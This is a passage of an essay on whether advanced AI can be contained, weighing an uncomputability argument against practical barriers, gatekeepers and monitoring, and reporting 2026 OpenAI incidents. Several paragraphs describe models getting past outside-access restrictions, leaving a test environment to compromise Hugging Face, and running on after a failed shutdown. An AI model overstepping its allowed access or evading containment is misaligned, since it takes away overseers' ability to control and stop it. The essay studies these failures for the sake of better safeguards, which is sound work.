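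Another of their examples concerns "busy beavers", tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The best five-state machine then known stopped after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody could confirm that it was the best possible, because about 40 other machines might have stopped later. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that it was. A proof about those particular machines was possible despite the lack of a general method. But the example also supports the pessimists, because it shows that a very small addition to a program can put it far beyond anyone's ability to predict. A six-state machine known in 2016 ran for more than 10^36,534 steps.

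Alfonseca and colleagues answer the point about restricted designs by noting that formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. They doubt that anyone could restrict a machine this much and still use it against epidemics or poverty. This is a good reason not to expect a proof about the whole AI, but the designers of a barrier need to verify only the barrier. A component that passes on only "yes" or "no" can be very simple, however complicated the AI behind it is.

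Real computers have limited memory, so an isolated program, one that receives no new input, must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state. A checker can run it until one of these happens. With 20 bits of memory, this takes at most about a million steps. With 300 bits, there are more possible states than atoms in the observable universe, so the method works in principle, but nobody could ever run a program through that many states.

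A time limit helps more. If a program can run for only an hour, a checker can first run a copy for an hour and look at the result. But the copy needs the same input, and a system that talks with people receives its input during the conversation. The checker would also have to predict what people would do with the output.

The most important gap in the argument is that a barrier can block an action without anyone having to predict it. A machine without a network connection cannot send an email, whatever its program writes. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition excludes this solution because it requires a control strategy to permit everything harmless, and disconnecting the machine also blocks harmless emails. Yet their proof depends on such a barrier, since it treats program T as harmless because T is isolated. They object elsewhere that complete isolation would give up the benefits of a superintelligence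 and that any communication carries some risk. These objections are reasonable, but they don't follow from the theorem.

The theorem does limit what an automatic gatekeeper can do. Suppose an AI may write any program, and other software decides which of these programs people may run outside. This gatekeeper will sometimes reject a harmless program, release a harmful one or fail to produce an answer. Designers can make it err toward rejection, for instance by releasing only programs that come with a checked proof of safety. They would lose some useful programs, and they would first have to define harm precisely, which nobody can yet do for programs that act in the wider world. The same limit applies if the gatekeeper is another AI. Developers can still gather evidence that a risk is small, but no universal test can show that it is zero.

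### Limits sized to a weaker system

A more practical objection is that a limit chosen for a weak system may fail against a stronger one. For example, a lock with a four-digit combination has 10,000 settings. A person who tries one a minute needs up to a week to open it, so a guard who walks past every day has a good chance of catching them. A machine that tries 100 a second needs less than two minutes, so the guard would probably miss it. A lock that jams after three wrong attempts gives the person and the machine the same 3 in 10,000 chance of opening it.

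Security tests raise the same difficulty, because a failed attack by a team of experts is evidence only about attackers with similar skill and patience. A more capable system might find a flaw they missed. A barrier with no flaws would still hold, but Lampson's doubt about listing every channel is a reason not to assume a barrier has none.

OpenAI has described a model designed for long tasks that worked for about an hour until it got past a restriction on outside access. The restriction had seemed adequate partly because earlier models, after failing to find a way past it, gave up on that part of the task. Getting past the restriction helped the model finish its work, so its behavior can be explained without assuming that it wanted to be free.

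*On Controllability of AI* quotes a claim that most researchers think confinement is impossible to maintain. This claim is about opinion, and the researchers may have had very different systems and barriers in mind. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is more direct evidence.

### Pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes the response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also redesigned its barriers so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet.

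OpenAI also extended its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered, a considerable burden for a company that competes on speed.

From 20 September until 1 October, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after its monitors detected that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) says that the upgrades made after July had "proved insufficient".

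Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in the September breach, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the breach continued as the model ran for another two and a half hours.

During the pause, OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers do not face.

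By late October, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported, the company had decided to train its frontier models without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes the arrangements since then, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises:

- Frontier models train in isolated environments with no live internet connection, and teams of OpenAI's own models keep testing the barriers.
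- Monitors track everything that frontier research models do. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.
- A model and its safeguards must pass a review before employees use the model, and again before its public release.

OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that the central system also stops model output if the system itself goes down, much as the rods in Turchin's reactor drop into place in an emergency. This directly addresses September's failure, and 35 seconds is less than 1/200 of two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds start only at the decision to halt, so a breach lasts longer if the monitors miss it or take 15 minutes to notice it.

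Using models to attack the barriers partly solves the problem of weak testers, because the testers improve along with the systems they test. But the newest model may still find a weakness that earlier models could not.

OpenAI uses isolated environments but acknowledges that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. Its strictest isolation also ends before a model is of much use. Once a model passes the first review, employees may use it with access to the internet and company systems, so safety then depends on the model's behaviour and on monitoring. The arrangement does show that a model can learn from stored data and simulated tasks, without live access during training.

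### Whether there is time to watch and stop

The standard reply to the argument from capability is that people can watch a system grow and stop it in time, as Bieger and colleagues recommended for a "baby" AI. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop, at least for a couple of weeks. The reply works in general only if overseers also have enough time between the first signs of a dangerous ability and its use.

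AI now helps build its successors, which could shorten that time. In August, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of rapid progress in its internal research, and it described frontier capabilities as "rapidly accelerating". EconoTimes reported that by mid-November OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, in its High tier for AI self-improvement.

Neither the warning nor the rating measures how much faster research has become, or how much of the increase comes from AI. A large increase from AI would leave much less time for checks. If AI doubled the pace of research, models would advance as far during a three-month safety review as they used to in six months.

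Developers also have to renew their assessments as models improve. In May, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. The argument covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so Anthropic would have to make it again for more capable ones.

None of this evidence suggests that a system would go from harmless to uncontrollable overnight. Developers still have weeks or months between model generations, which is enough time to run tests and delay a release. It may not be enough to invent and check new safeguards if capabilities advance twice as fast and safety work does not. Overseers have far less time within a single training run, and in September two and a half hours passed before the model stopped.

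How much this matters depends on why the risk is low. If barriers have held against testers as capable as the newest models, a delay of a few weeks may be enough to check them again. If a barrier has held only because the models behind it were too weak or gave up too soon, as OpenAI's earlier models did, its record is weak evidence that it will hold against the next model.

As capabilities grow, safeguards have to provide more of the protection, and a developer that cannot show its safeguards are ready would have to hold back its next model.
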